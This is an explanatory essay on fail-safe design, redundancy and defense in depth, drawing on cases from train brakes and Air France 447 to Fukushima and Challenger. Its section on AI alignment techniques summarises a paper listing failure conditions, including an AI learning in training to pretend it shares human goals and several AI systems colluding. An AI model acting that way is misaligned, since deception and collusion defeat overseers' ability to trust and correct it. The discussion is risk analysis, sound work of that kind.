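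The choice among fail-safe, fail-operational and gracefully degrading designs depends on whether the system can reach a safe state before a failure does harm. If it can, a fail-safe design is usually enough. Otherwise the system has to keep working, at least in a reduced form.

### A train brake and a reactor

A fail-safe system can fail often, as long as its failures leave it in a safe state. On a train, air pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts or a car comes uncoupled, the pressure drops, and air stored in a tank on each car applies the brakes. Suppose a freight train has 100 hoses and each bursts once in 100,000 trips. The train then stops unexpectedly about once in 1,000 trips. That is not very reliable, but a burst hose doesn't leave the train without brakes.

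A system is fail-safe only against particular failures. A train's air brakes apply when they lose air, but worn brake pads still weaken them. The air tanks on the cars slowly leak, so a parked train also needs hand brakes. An unexpected stop is harmless only if the signals keep the next train from hitting the stopped one.

A nuclear reactor needs fail-operational cooling even if its control rods are fail-safe. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within seconds by absorbing neutrons. But radioactive decay in the fuel still produces about 6% of the reactor's full heat just after shutdown, and around half a percent a day later. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, which can damage the core if nothing carries it away.

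### A door in a fire and in a burglary

An electric door lock can open or stay locked when it loses power. In a fire it should open so that people can get out and firefighters can get in. In a burglary it should stay locked, which engineers call fail-secure, so that the burglar can't get in by cutting the power. Neither choice is always safe, because the loss of power alone doesn't show which danger is present.

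Designers can avoid part of the conflict by treating the two sides of the door differently. A mechanical handle on the inside lets people out at any time, while the outside stays locked. Firefighters still need a key. Connecting the lock to the fire alarm would let them in, but a burglar could set off the alarm. The designer has to decide whether it would be worse to keep firefighters out or let a burglar in, and the answer may differ between an office full of people and a vault where nobody works.

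### How long a backup has to last

An airliner's safe state is on the ground, which may be three hours away. A driverless car can stop much sooner, but it has to keep steering and braking until it stops. From 65 miles per hour, braking gently to a stop takes about ten seconds, and reaching the next highway exit might take 100 seconds.

Suppose the main system has failed, and its backup has a failure rate of one per 10,000 hours. The chance that the backup also fails before the car reaches the exit is about 1 in 360,000. For the aircraft it is about 1 in 3,300, more than 100 times higher, so the aircraft needs a more reliable backup or more than one. Both figures assume that the backup was working when the main system failed and doesn't share the fault that disabled it.

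The car's safe state is usually called a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. "Minimal" is more accurate than "safe", because a car that has stopped in a fast lane or on a railway crossing is still in danger. As with the door, the best state depends on the situation.

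In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must show that it poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it on the road. The European Union already had its own approval rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

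The UN rules call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition" and set out when a vehicle must reach it, but not how or where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance, says the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond a highway exit or in the nearest parking spot. This flexibility makes sense because the best place to stop depends partly on which of the vehicle's systems still work. A car that can no longer detect traffic on its right may be safer stopping in its lane than crossing two others to reach the shoulder.

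The same flexibility makes poor stops harder to identify. *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft by the engineering society SAE, pointed out that manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach the required condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place, which the draft did not define. They also would not have to report conflicts during the maneuver, such as cutting off a cyclist while pulling over. A manufacturer's reports could then look good even if its cars often stopped in dangerous places. The forum amended the fallback requirements before adopting the rules (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so the criticism may not apply to the final text.

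### Aircraft structures: from retirement to inspection

In aircraft structures, "fail-safe" means the structure can still carry its load after one member has failed. Engineers in other fields would call that fail-operational. Fail-safe design replaced an older approach, safe-life, which TU Delft's *Design philosophies* describes as the number of flights or hours during which a structure's strength is unlikely to fall below the design strength. The airline retires the part before it reaches that limit. Safe-life doesn't rely on inspectors to find cracks, so safety depends on predicting the life correctly.

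The prediction was badly wrong for the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. In 1954 two Comets broke up at high altitude, killing 56 people, after cracks formed at window openings in the fuselage. Each aircraft had made about 1,000 flights, whereas a fuselage had lasted about 16,000 simulated flights in a full-scale test.

TU Delft attributes the difference to an overload test on the same fuselage before the fatigue test. The overload had redistributed the stresses and relieved the places most likely to crack, so the test fuselage lasted longer than an ordinary one. When investigators repeated the test with an aircraft from service, it failed after 3,000 flights. Using the first result cautiously might not have prevented the accidents, because dividing 16,000 flights by five would still have given a safe life of 3,200 flights, about three times as many as the lost aircraft had made.

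Fail-safe structures have several members to share the load, like the hoist with four thin cables. They also saved money, because airlines could use parts for longer. The method depends on someone finding a broken member before the others fail, but the early rule set no time limit for this. The US Air Force's *Structures Bulletin* lists the missing time limit among the rule's shortcomings, along with continuing damage in the neighboring structure.

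The FAA's (2011) timeline of fatigue rules lists a 1977 accident to a Dan-Air Boeing 707 among the events that changed them. The cargo aircraft lost half of its horizontal tail while approaching Lusaka, Zambia, and all six people on board died. Fatigue had cracked a tail structure that was supposed to be fail-safe, and inspectors had not found the crack.

In 1978 regulators added damage tolerance, which assumes that every structure contains flaws from its first day. Engineers calculate how fast a crack will grow and schedule inspections between the time it becomes detectable and the time it becomes critical. If that period lasts 10,000 flights, inspecting every 5,000 flights gives inspectors two chances to find the crack. If they miss a crack one time in ten, they will miss it both times once in 100, provided that the two misses are independent. The misses would not be independent if the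 crack were under sealant that nobody removed.

TU Delft's *Design & certification approach* emphasizes that damage tolerance did not replace the earlier methods. Parts that cannot be inspected still have a safe life. Structures with several load paths remain fail-safe but now need scheduled inspections. In structures with only one load path, cracks must grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them.

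In April 1988, Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost about 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, but the crew landed the aircraft. Many small cracks had formed along the riveted joints, which were prone to corrosion in the warm, humid sea air. Boeing had advised the airline to inspect these joints, but according to TU Delft the airline did not do the required inspection.

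Widespread cracking of this kind also undermines fail-safe design. Suppose corrosion has reduced the capacity of each of the hoist's four cables from 5 tons to 3. Together they can hold 12 tons, so they still lift the 10-ton load, and nothing shows that the hoist can no longer lose a cable safely. When one breaks, the other three can hold only 9 tons, and the load falls.

The last requirement in the FAA's timeline is the limit of validity (LOV), the number of flights or hours up to which test evidence and analysis support the inspection program. An airline can't fly the aircraft beyond that limit without new evidence, so the rules again include a form of retirement age, even for structures that mechanics inspect regularly.

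### Airbus's normal, alternate and direct laws

Airbus flight computers degrade gracefully by changing their control law, the rule that converts the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes the A330's laws. One of the main differences between them concerns stalls, which happen when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

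| Control law | Moving the stick forward or back controls | Moving it sideways controls | Protection against a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | How sharply the flight path curves up or down | Rate of roll | Computers prevent it |
| Alternate 1 | How sharply the flight path curves up or down | Rate of roll | Mainly a warning |
| Alternate 2 | How sharply the flight path curves up or down | Position of the roll surfaces | Mainly a warning |
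| Direct | Position of the elevators | Position of the roll surfaces | A warning |

In normal law the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. This protection needs reliable data. The computers use the middle value of three airspeed readings. If one reading differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate 2 law. They also switch to alternate 2 law if the airspeed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in a second.

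Giving up the protection is reasonable when the data is bad, because a computer acting on a false airspeed might push the nose down for no reason. But the pilots then have to fly an aircraft that is harder to control while their instruments are unreliable.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris carrying 228 people. At 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected and the flight control computers switched to a form of the alternate 2 control law while the captain was resting outside the cockpit. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the control system reacted as designed.

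The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. It stalled within about a minute. Neither copilot identified the stall, nor did the captain when he returned. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died. The original fault, incorrect speed readings, had lasted only 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right.

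The BEA found several reasons why the crew did not understand the situation. The warning display listed consequences of the disagreement between airspeed readings, such as the change of control law, but not the disagreement itself. In this version of alternate law, the aircraft could also slow into a stall without the pilot pulling back on the stick, so he lacked a physical cue that older aircraft give.

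The stall warning added to the confusion. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid, and the warning stopped. The cutoff was meant to prevent false alarms, but the stall brought the measured speeds below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he apparently reacted by pulling the nose back up.

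Neither copilot had received in-flight training at high altitude in manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Their simulator stall exercises were at about 10,000 feet, and they knew in advance that the warning was coming. The margin is much smaller at cruising altitude, where the wings' normal angle to the airflow is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the warning.

The safety analysis relied on the crew to steady the aircraft first, then diagnose the problem and find the right procedure. The BEA concluded that surprise can take away both abilities at once, leaving the safety model in "common failure mode". Ice had disabled the three speed readings together, and the resulting confusion then prevented the crew from acting as the backup.

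Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise without straying far from their flight path. The airline, Airbus and the regulators took those flights as evidence that the procedure controlled the risk, although crews had repeatedly failed to apply it and had tended to dismiss stall warnings as false. Air France had begun replacing the probes and modified the first aircraft on May 30, two days before the accident.

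French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court cleared both companies in 2023, finding imprudent errors but no indisputable causal link to the accident. In May 2026 an appeals court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter. The trade publication Airways reports that the judges said the companies should have addressed the known risks of probe icing and inadequate pilot training sooner. Airbus said it would appeal, according to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026).

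### Stops, spares and practice

A fail-safe design reduces availability. A computer that stops whenever its two channels disagree stops about twice as often as a single channel fails. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance of a stop on a ten-hour trip is about 1 in 500, which a train operator might accept.

An aircraft designer could make the system fail-operational by adding a second computer of the same kind. If the two computers fail independently, the chance of losing both on a ten-hour flight is about 1 in 250,000. The second computer doubles the number of channels and needs a separate power supply and wiring.

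Graceful degradation can need less equipment, but people have to be able to use what remains. The BEA points out that after initial training, a pilot is unlikely to come close to a stall more than a few times in a career. Making the normal mode more reliable gives pilots even less experience with the degraded modes. Airlines can partly compensate with manual flying and simulator sessions, but a pilot who expects the failure isn't practicing responding to surprise.

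A driverless car has no pilot who could be surprised, so its manufacturer can test the emergency stop thousands of times in simulation. Engineers still have to include the right combinations of faults, traffic and places to stop in those tests.

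## Defense in depth: when layers of protection multiply and when they do not

A driverless car's emergency stop is a second layer of protection, because the car needs it only after its main driving system has failed. Defense in depth uses a series of such layers, each meant to work if the earlier ones fail. A factory that stores a flammable solvent might keep sparks away from it to prevent a fire, install gas detectors to find leaks, fit sprinklers to control a fire that starts anyway, build firewalls to contain it, and rehearse an evacuation to get people out.

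Redundant parts, by contrast, do the same job at the same stage. A second sprinkler pump is redundant, while an evacuation plan is another layer. The difference affects whether a system may operate with a part or layer missing. An airline can dispatch an A340-600 with one of its four pitch-control computers broken, because the other three do the same work. But according to the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), having several elements of defense does not justify running a reactor without one of them.

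### Five levels of protection for a reactor

A typical water-cooled reactor has four physical barriers around its radioactive material: the solid fuel, the metal tubes that hold it, the sealed cooling circuit, and the strong containment structure around the reactor. The IAEA's five levels of defense are meant to keep these barriers intact and to protect people if they fail.

| Level | Purpose | Main means |
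|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | Conservative design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect failures and bring the plant back to normal | Control and protection systems, monitoring |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling and other safety systems, accident procedures |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident | Extra equipment, containment, plans for managing the accident |
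| 5 | Reduce the harm from a radioactive release | Emergency response outside the plant, such as evacuation |

Other reliability methods work within these levels. Margin belongs mainly to level 1, for example, and spare emergency pumps to level 3. Early versions of the scheme had only three levels, and engineers added the other two after studying severe accidents. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses all five.

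### When the failure chances multiply

The argument that layers make a system extremely safe has three premises:

1. A threat does harm only if it gets past every layer.
2. Each layer stops most threats.
3. The layers fail independently, so a threat that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

If all three are true, the failure chances multiply. Four layers that each miss 1 threat in 10 together let through 1 in 10,000.

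The third premise is the weakest. Suppose each layer still misses 1 threat in 10 overall, but 1 threat in 100 defeats every layer.

| Number of layers | Threats that get through if layers are independent | Threats that get through if 1 in 100 defeats every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1.8 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.07 in 100 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 in 100 |

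The total probability of failure can't fall below 1 in 100, however many similar layers the designer adds. The shared threats limit the benefit of extra layers, just as the beta factor limits the benefit of spare components.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. The fourth layer stops 9 in 10 threats when engineers test it alone, but only about 1 in 16 of the threats that get past the first three layers, because most of these can defeat every layer. To find out how much a layer adds, engineers have to test it on threats that have already got past the others.

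In 1996, the IAEA called independence between levels a key element of defense in depth. It also warned that a fire, flood or earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. For some events, such as the sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, independent levels may not be feasible. Engineers then have to rely on precautions such as extra margin, careful choice of materials and regular inspection.

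### Reason's Swiss cheese

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) gave the best-known picture of defense in depth, comparing protective layers to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses, which keep opening, closing and moving. One hole does not normally cause an accident, but a hazard can get through when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people working directly with the system, such as the Chernobyl operators' switching off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that result from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as unreliable alarms or too few staff, and they can stay hidden for years.

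The model grew out of nuclear engineering. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to an evening in a pub in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes.

Critics object that the Swiss cheese model doesn't explain why holes line up. Larouzee and Le Coze quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who complains that the model assumes independent barriers and leaves the alignment partly to chance. Adding a slice helps a lot if holes line up by chance, but another slice of the same kind hardly helps if one cause opens a hole in every slice.

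For example, AHRQ's *Swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, lists several checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient. Staff label the side on scans, the surgeon marks the site when first meeting the patient, and the team checks the mark and the records again in the operating room. In an emergency, the surgeon may first meet the patient in the operating room, and hurried staff may mislabel the scan and skip the final check.

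Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics consider only the simplified drawing from 2000. Some of Reason's earlier diagrams show management decisions directly weakening the barriers. His text also allows for shared causes, such as a staff shortage that could lead to missed inspections, tired operators and a slow emergency response. The criticism therefore applies more to the drawing than to Reason's full account.

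But most people know the model through the drawing, and they interpret it differently. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 volunteers, mostly from health care quality and safety, who said they knew the model well. When he asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice. His five answer options did not include looking for a cause that several slices share.

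### One tsunami at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in northeastern Japan from the power grid. The three of its six reactors that were running shut down automatically. Emergency diesel generators started, and the cooling systems began to remove the remaining heat. The ground shook harder than the designers had assumed, but the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* reports no sign of damage to the main safety features, because Japanese plants had large margins against earthquakes.

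They had no comparable margin against floods. The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls, designed for 5.5 meters, held it back. About ten minutes after that, a wave reaching 14 to 15 meters flooded the site. It wrecked the shoreline pumps that supplied cooling water to the plant and most of the generators. It also flooded the lower floors of the buildings, which contained generators and switchgear, the equipment that controls and distributes electricity. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost their batteries too, so the operators could no longer read the instruments.

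The plant had 13 emergency generators, and 12 stopped supplying power. Ten needed seawater for cooling. The other three used air, a design difference that should have protected them from the loss of the seawater pumps. Two of them apparently escaped the flood, but their switchgear was in a basement that flooded. Only one generator kept supplying power, an air-cooled one at Unit 6 in a separate building at a higher elevation.

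The flood defeated the IAEA's first three levels at once and left the operators without the means to carry out the fourth. They prepared to inject water with firefighting pumps, but these worked only at low pressure. To lower the pressure in the reactors, the operators had to open relief valves, which needed electricity and compressed air. In Unit 1, the fuel was damaged within about five hours of the tsunami, and the operators first injected water after about 12 hours. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, their containments failed, and hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings. Only the fifth level remained, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

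Some equipment lasted longer because it did not depend on what the flood had destroyed. Unit 2 had a cooling pump driven by the reactor's own steam. Its designers intended it to run for at least four hours with battery-powered controls, but it ran for about 68 hours without battery power. At Unit 6, the surviving generator powered the cooling system of a second generator, which then supplied Units 5 and 6. Both reactors reached a safe, cold state on March 20.

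TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, had some warning. Between 2007 and 2009, its trial calculations predicted a tsunami of about 15 meters. The company and the regulator wanted further studies, and neither took interim precautions in response. After a separate 2009 estimate of 6.1 meters, TEPCO raised some pump motors but did not protect the generators from flooding.

Japan set up a new nuclear regulator in 2012. Its rules, in force since 2013, require new measures for severe accidents and stronger protection against a single cause disabling every safety function, including a fresh assessment of earthquakes and tsunamis. Other countries reassessed their plants against extreme local hazards and added backup sources of power and water. The IAEA concluded that defense in depth was still valid, but that every level needed adequate independence, redundancy, diversity and protection against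 hazards.

### Do AI alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers also appeal to defense in depth, which raises the question of what their layers have in common. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a paper presented to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, examine seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems that do not cause harm. They identify seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

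- Developers are unwilling to pay the technique's cost in money or performance.
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in a sudden jump.
- An AI learns early in training to pretend that it shares human goals.
- Several AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes an AI behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
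- Good behavior learned in training changes dangerously in new situations.

Dung and Mai then reason through all 49 combinations, using published research but no experiments of their own. The table counts the results.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate an AI's answers, and training favors the kind they prefer | 5 |
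| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The AI explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
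| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, and the results train a stronger AI | 2 |

The first three techniques fit most easily into how companies already train AI, but they share five of the seven conditions, so using all three adds less protection than it seems. All the techniques except Scientist AI may fail if good behavior doesn't carry over to new situations. Debate and representation engineering share only that weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but their cost may discourage companies from using them.

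Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and their lists as incomplete. Their paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, they mark iterated amplification in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both, which would raise the count from two to four. The counts also give likely and remote conditions equal weight.

Techniques that can fail under the same condition don't necessarily all fail whenever it occurs. Suppose a condition holds in 1 case in 10, and while it holds, each of three techniques has an independent 50% chance of failing. Each technique then fails in 1 case in 20, and all three fail together in 1 case in 80. That is 100 times as often as multiplying their individual failure rates would suggest, but a quarter as often as a single technique fails.

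The seven techniques are also more like diverse ways of doing one job than the successive levels of protection in a reactor, because all of them try to produce a well-behaved AI. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, which could limit the harm if an AI behaves badly anyway, though they consider these promising additions. Their results are therefore a reason not to rely on the three standard training methods alone, but they don't measure how safe a complete set of layers would be.

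### What imperfect layers are worth

In the earlier example, four layers with a shared weakness let through 100 times as many threats as four independent layers, but only a tenth as many as a single layer. Additional layers are useless only if every threat that defeats the first also defeats the rest.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the cooling failed and the core was badly damaged, but the containment prevented a major release of radioactive material. Chernobyl's reactor had no containment vessel, and its 1986 accident caused a very large release. The accidents differed in other ways too, but the containment at Three Mile Island was valuable even though several earlier protections had failed.

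Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1 time in 100 with ten that each fail 1 time in 10. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If they always fail together, they fail 1 time in 10, which is worse than the single technique. The ten are better if they all fail together less than about 1 time in 100. Dung and Mai doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, partly because every technique depends on fallible people and equipment, so they favor layers.

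Later layers can also reduce harm without making an accident less likely. An evacuation, for example, can move people out of the path of a radioactive release. Other layers give operators more time to respond. Unit 2's steam-driven pump kept cooling the reactor for almost three days, but the operators could not restore another source of cooling before it stopped.

A mediocre layer whose weaknesses differ from those of the existing layers can add more protection than a good layer that shares them. In the four-layer example, a fifth layer like the others would still let about 1 threat in 100 through. A layer that stopped only half of all threats, including half of those the other four all miss, would reduce this to 1 in 200. Any new layer costs money and may hide faults in the older ones, so designers should first ask which threats the existing layers all miss. At Fukushima, another generator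 with its switchgear in the same basement would have added almost no protection, while watertight rooms for the existing switchgear could have kept two more generators working.

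## How redundancy can add complexity and risk

Adding a safeguard can make a system less safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that there is too little slack to stop one failure from spreading. Redundancy adds parts, which creates more possible interactions. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) cites Perrow's view that the Space Shuttle's many backups made it unpredictable even to its designers.

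Duplicating every part of a ten-part system raises the number of pairs that might interact from 45 to 190. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to check which ones do. Switching to a spare can also cause problems. Brooker (2019), a cloud-computing engineer, gives the example of a standby database. Its caches, the fast memory that normally holds frequently used data, start empty, so it may not be able to carry the full load.

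Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, extended the argument to people. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities, and Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure. In passages reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he describes three ways redundancy can backfire: an extra component can cause a failure that disables all the others, people who share a job may each do less of it, and people who feel protected may take bigger risks.

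### The part that blocked Fermi 1's coolant

Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, partly melted in 1966 because of a component meant to make a meltdown less dangerous. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that someone realized late in the design that molten fuel could collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The designers added a cone-shaped guide to spread the fuel and covered it with six thin sheets of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

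The sheets lay in the path of the liquid sodium that cooled the reactor. Two came loose, and on October 5, 1966, part of the core lost almost all its coolant flow. Touran (2022) puts the obstruction at 97%. Two fuel assemblies partly melted, radiation alarms sounded, and the operators shut the reactor down. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi, Unit 1*, there was no abnormal release to the environment, but the reactor did not restart for three years and nine months.

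The operators had some warning. In June the sodium leaving one fuel assembly was 20% to 25% hotter than elsewhere, and in August the difference reached 40% to 47%. They suspected faulty sensors and moved four assemblies to check. Investigators removed one loose sheet in March 1968. They did not discover that a second was missing until November, after draining the reactor, according to Costello (1969) in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*. Costello thought the second sheet, which was flatter, was more likely to have blocked the flow.

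The sheets were there in case the reactor lost all its coolant flow. Engineers later decided that this could not happen and did not replace the sheets, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*.

A safeguard is always present, even if the danger it guards against never occurs. Suppose an accident would happen once in 10,000 years without a safeguard, and the safeguard would prevent nine in ten such accidents. The safeguard is worth having only if it causes an equally bad accident less often than once in about 11,000 years. Lochbaum argues that reviewers could have avoided the Fermi meltdown by asking what would happen if a sheet came loose.

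### Two engines or three

An extra engine gives an aircraft another way to stay in the air, but also another engine that can explode. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in 10,000, 1% of failures destroy the aircraft outright, and any one engine is enough to keep flying. If *p* is the chance that an engine fails and *c* is the share of failures that destroy the aircraft, the chance of losing an aircraft with *n* engines is about

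npc + (p(1 − c))ⁿ

The first term covers destructive failures. The second covers flights on which every engine simply stops.

| Engines | Losses per million flights from a destructive failure | Losses per million flights because every engine stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 | about 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.000001 | about 3 |

Adding a second engine makes losing the aircraft about 50 times less likely, but adding a third then makes it about 50% more likely. The third engine removes a risk of roughly *p*² and adds one of *pc*, so it helps only if *c* is smaller than *p*. In this example, that means fewer than one engine failure in 10,000 could be destructive. A third engine does help when engines are much less reliable. If each failed on one flight in 50, an aircraft with two engines would be lost on about 8 flights in 10,000, and one with three on about 6.

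Extra engines can make an aircraft less safe, because an engine can explode and damage other systems. Downer gives an example in which four engines are worse than two, although Perrow had used a similar one to say that four are better. Downer also reports that Boeing used its own figures to argue that the 777 was safer with two. In July 1989, the tail engine of a three-engine United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The other two engines still provided plenty of thrust, but fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, and the crew could steer only by changing the power of the remaining engines. In *The power of aircraft hydraulic redundancy systems*, Van Rensselar (2013) reports that an engine disc on a Qantas A380 exploded in 2010 and a fragment cut a hydraulic line in the wing.

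Until 1985, US rules generally kept two-engine airliners within an hour of an airport, which ruled out the most direct ocean routes. Regulators then allowed longer distances in stages as engines became more reliable. The personal website heltaher gives a recent rate of about one engine shutdown per 500,000 hours, one-fiftieth of the 1985 rate.

Suppose each flight lasts ten hours and a diversion takes three. If engine failures were independent, both engines would stop about once in 1.7 million flights at the 1985 rate, and about once in 4 billion at the recent rate.

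No twin-engine airliner on a long flight over water is known to have crashed because both engines failed independently. Shared causes of failure are a bigger concern, and adding engines doesn't necessarily protect against them. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, and they restarted only after the aircraft descended out of the cloud. In 2001 a fuel leak stopped both engines of an Airbus A330, which glided to the Azores. Downer notes that airlines approved for long twin-engine flights over water must have a different person do a given maintenance job on each engine.

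### Healthy computers that disagree

Voting among computers works well if a fault looks the same to all of them. A Byzantine fault gives different information to different parts of the system. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them may send conflicting messages.

Suppose computer A reads a sensor and sends the value to computers B and C. A is faulty, and sends "high" to B and "low" to C. When B and C exchange the values they received, B has one "high" and one "low". B would have the same messages if A had correctly sent "high" to both and C were faulty. B therefore has to use "high", because that would be the right value if C were the faulty computer. By the same reasoning, C has to use "low", so two healthy computers act on different values.

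A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. If A is faulty, B, C and D pass on what they received, so all three have the same set of values and can apply the same rule, such as taking the majority. If A is working and C is faulty, B and D each have two correct values and at most one wrong one.

The argument extends to more faults if each of the three computers stands for a group of *f* computers. Three groups cannot guarantee agreement when all the computers in one group are faulty, so tolerating *f* Byzantine faults takes at least 3*f* + 1 computers, or four for one fault and seven for two. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved this in 1980. Their result assumes that a computer can misreport what another one sent. Fewer computers would be enough if every message carried a signature that no other computer could forge, because B and C could then prove that A had sent conflicting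 values.

The Space Shuttle had four primary computers, but a Byzantine fault still defeated their voting. On May 13, 2008, technicians were loading propellant into Discovery for mission STS-124 when computer 4 disagreed with the other three, which voted it out. Three seconds later, computer 2 also disagreed. *STS-124* (Bergin, 2008) reports that engineers powered down both and ran a diagnostic check, and that the last two computers then also disagreed.

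All four computers were healthy. According to NASA's *Test Stories*, the fault was a cracked diode in a unit that passed data to them. The crack weakened some signals, and the least sensitive receiver apparently missed them first. As the crack widened, other receivers missed them too. Four computers could have tolerated the fault, but NASA's software for detecting and removing faulty units was not designed correctly for this case, so it removed healthy ones. Engineers replaced the data unit, and Discovery launched on May 31. About 25 years earlier, a technician in a laboratory had used the wrong resistors, which split the four computers two against two.

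Extra rules for keeping computers in agreement can have the same weakness. Researchers bombarded a chip with radiation to test TTP/C, a communication system originally developed for cars. The chip sometimes sent messages slightly too early, so units with fast clocks accepted them while units with slow clocks rejected them. A rule meant to keep all the units consistent then stopped the two groups from communicating, and in several tests the whole system failed. Later versions of the chip have better protection.

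### The second seal on the Shuttle's boosters

The Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters were stacks of steel segments with rubber O-rings that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. Morton Thiokol based the boosters on the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had one ring per joint, and added a second as a backup. The extra ring required a longer joint, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the longer joint bent more easily under pressure.

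A 1977 test showed that the joint in the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters opened under pressure, although Thiokol had expected it to close. If it opened far enough, the second O-ring could lose contact with the metal. NASA still classified the joint as redundant in 1980, even though its engineers did not know whether the second O-ring would seal once the pressure passed 40% of its maximum. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center removed that classification in December 1982, but managers at NASA and Thiokol continued to think of the joint as redundant.

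Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to reach the rings. When it damaged the first ring in one joint in 1981 and in more joints in 1984, they accepted the damage. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing. In January 1985 gas got past a first ring. Thiokol justified further flights partly by assuming that the second ring would work, and NASA's senior review the next month called the damage acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy".

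On a flight that April, the first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice what was thought to be the maximum. The second ring was damaged but held. Redundancy probably saved that crew, but it also allowed the flights to continue.

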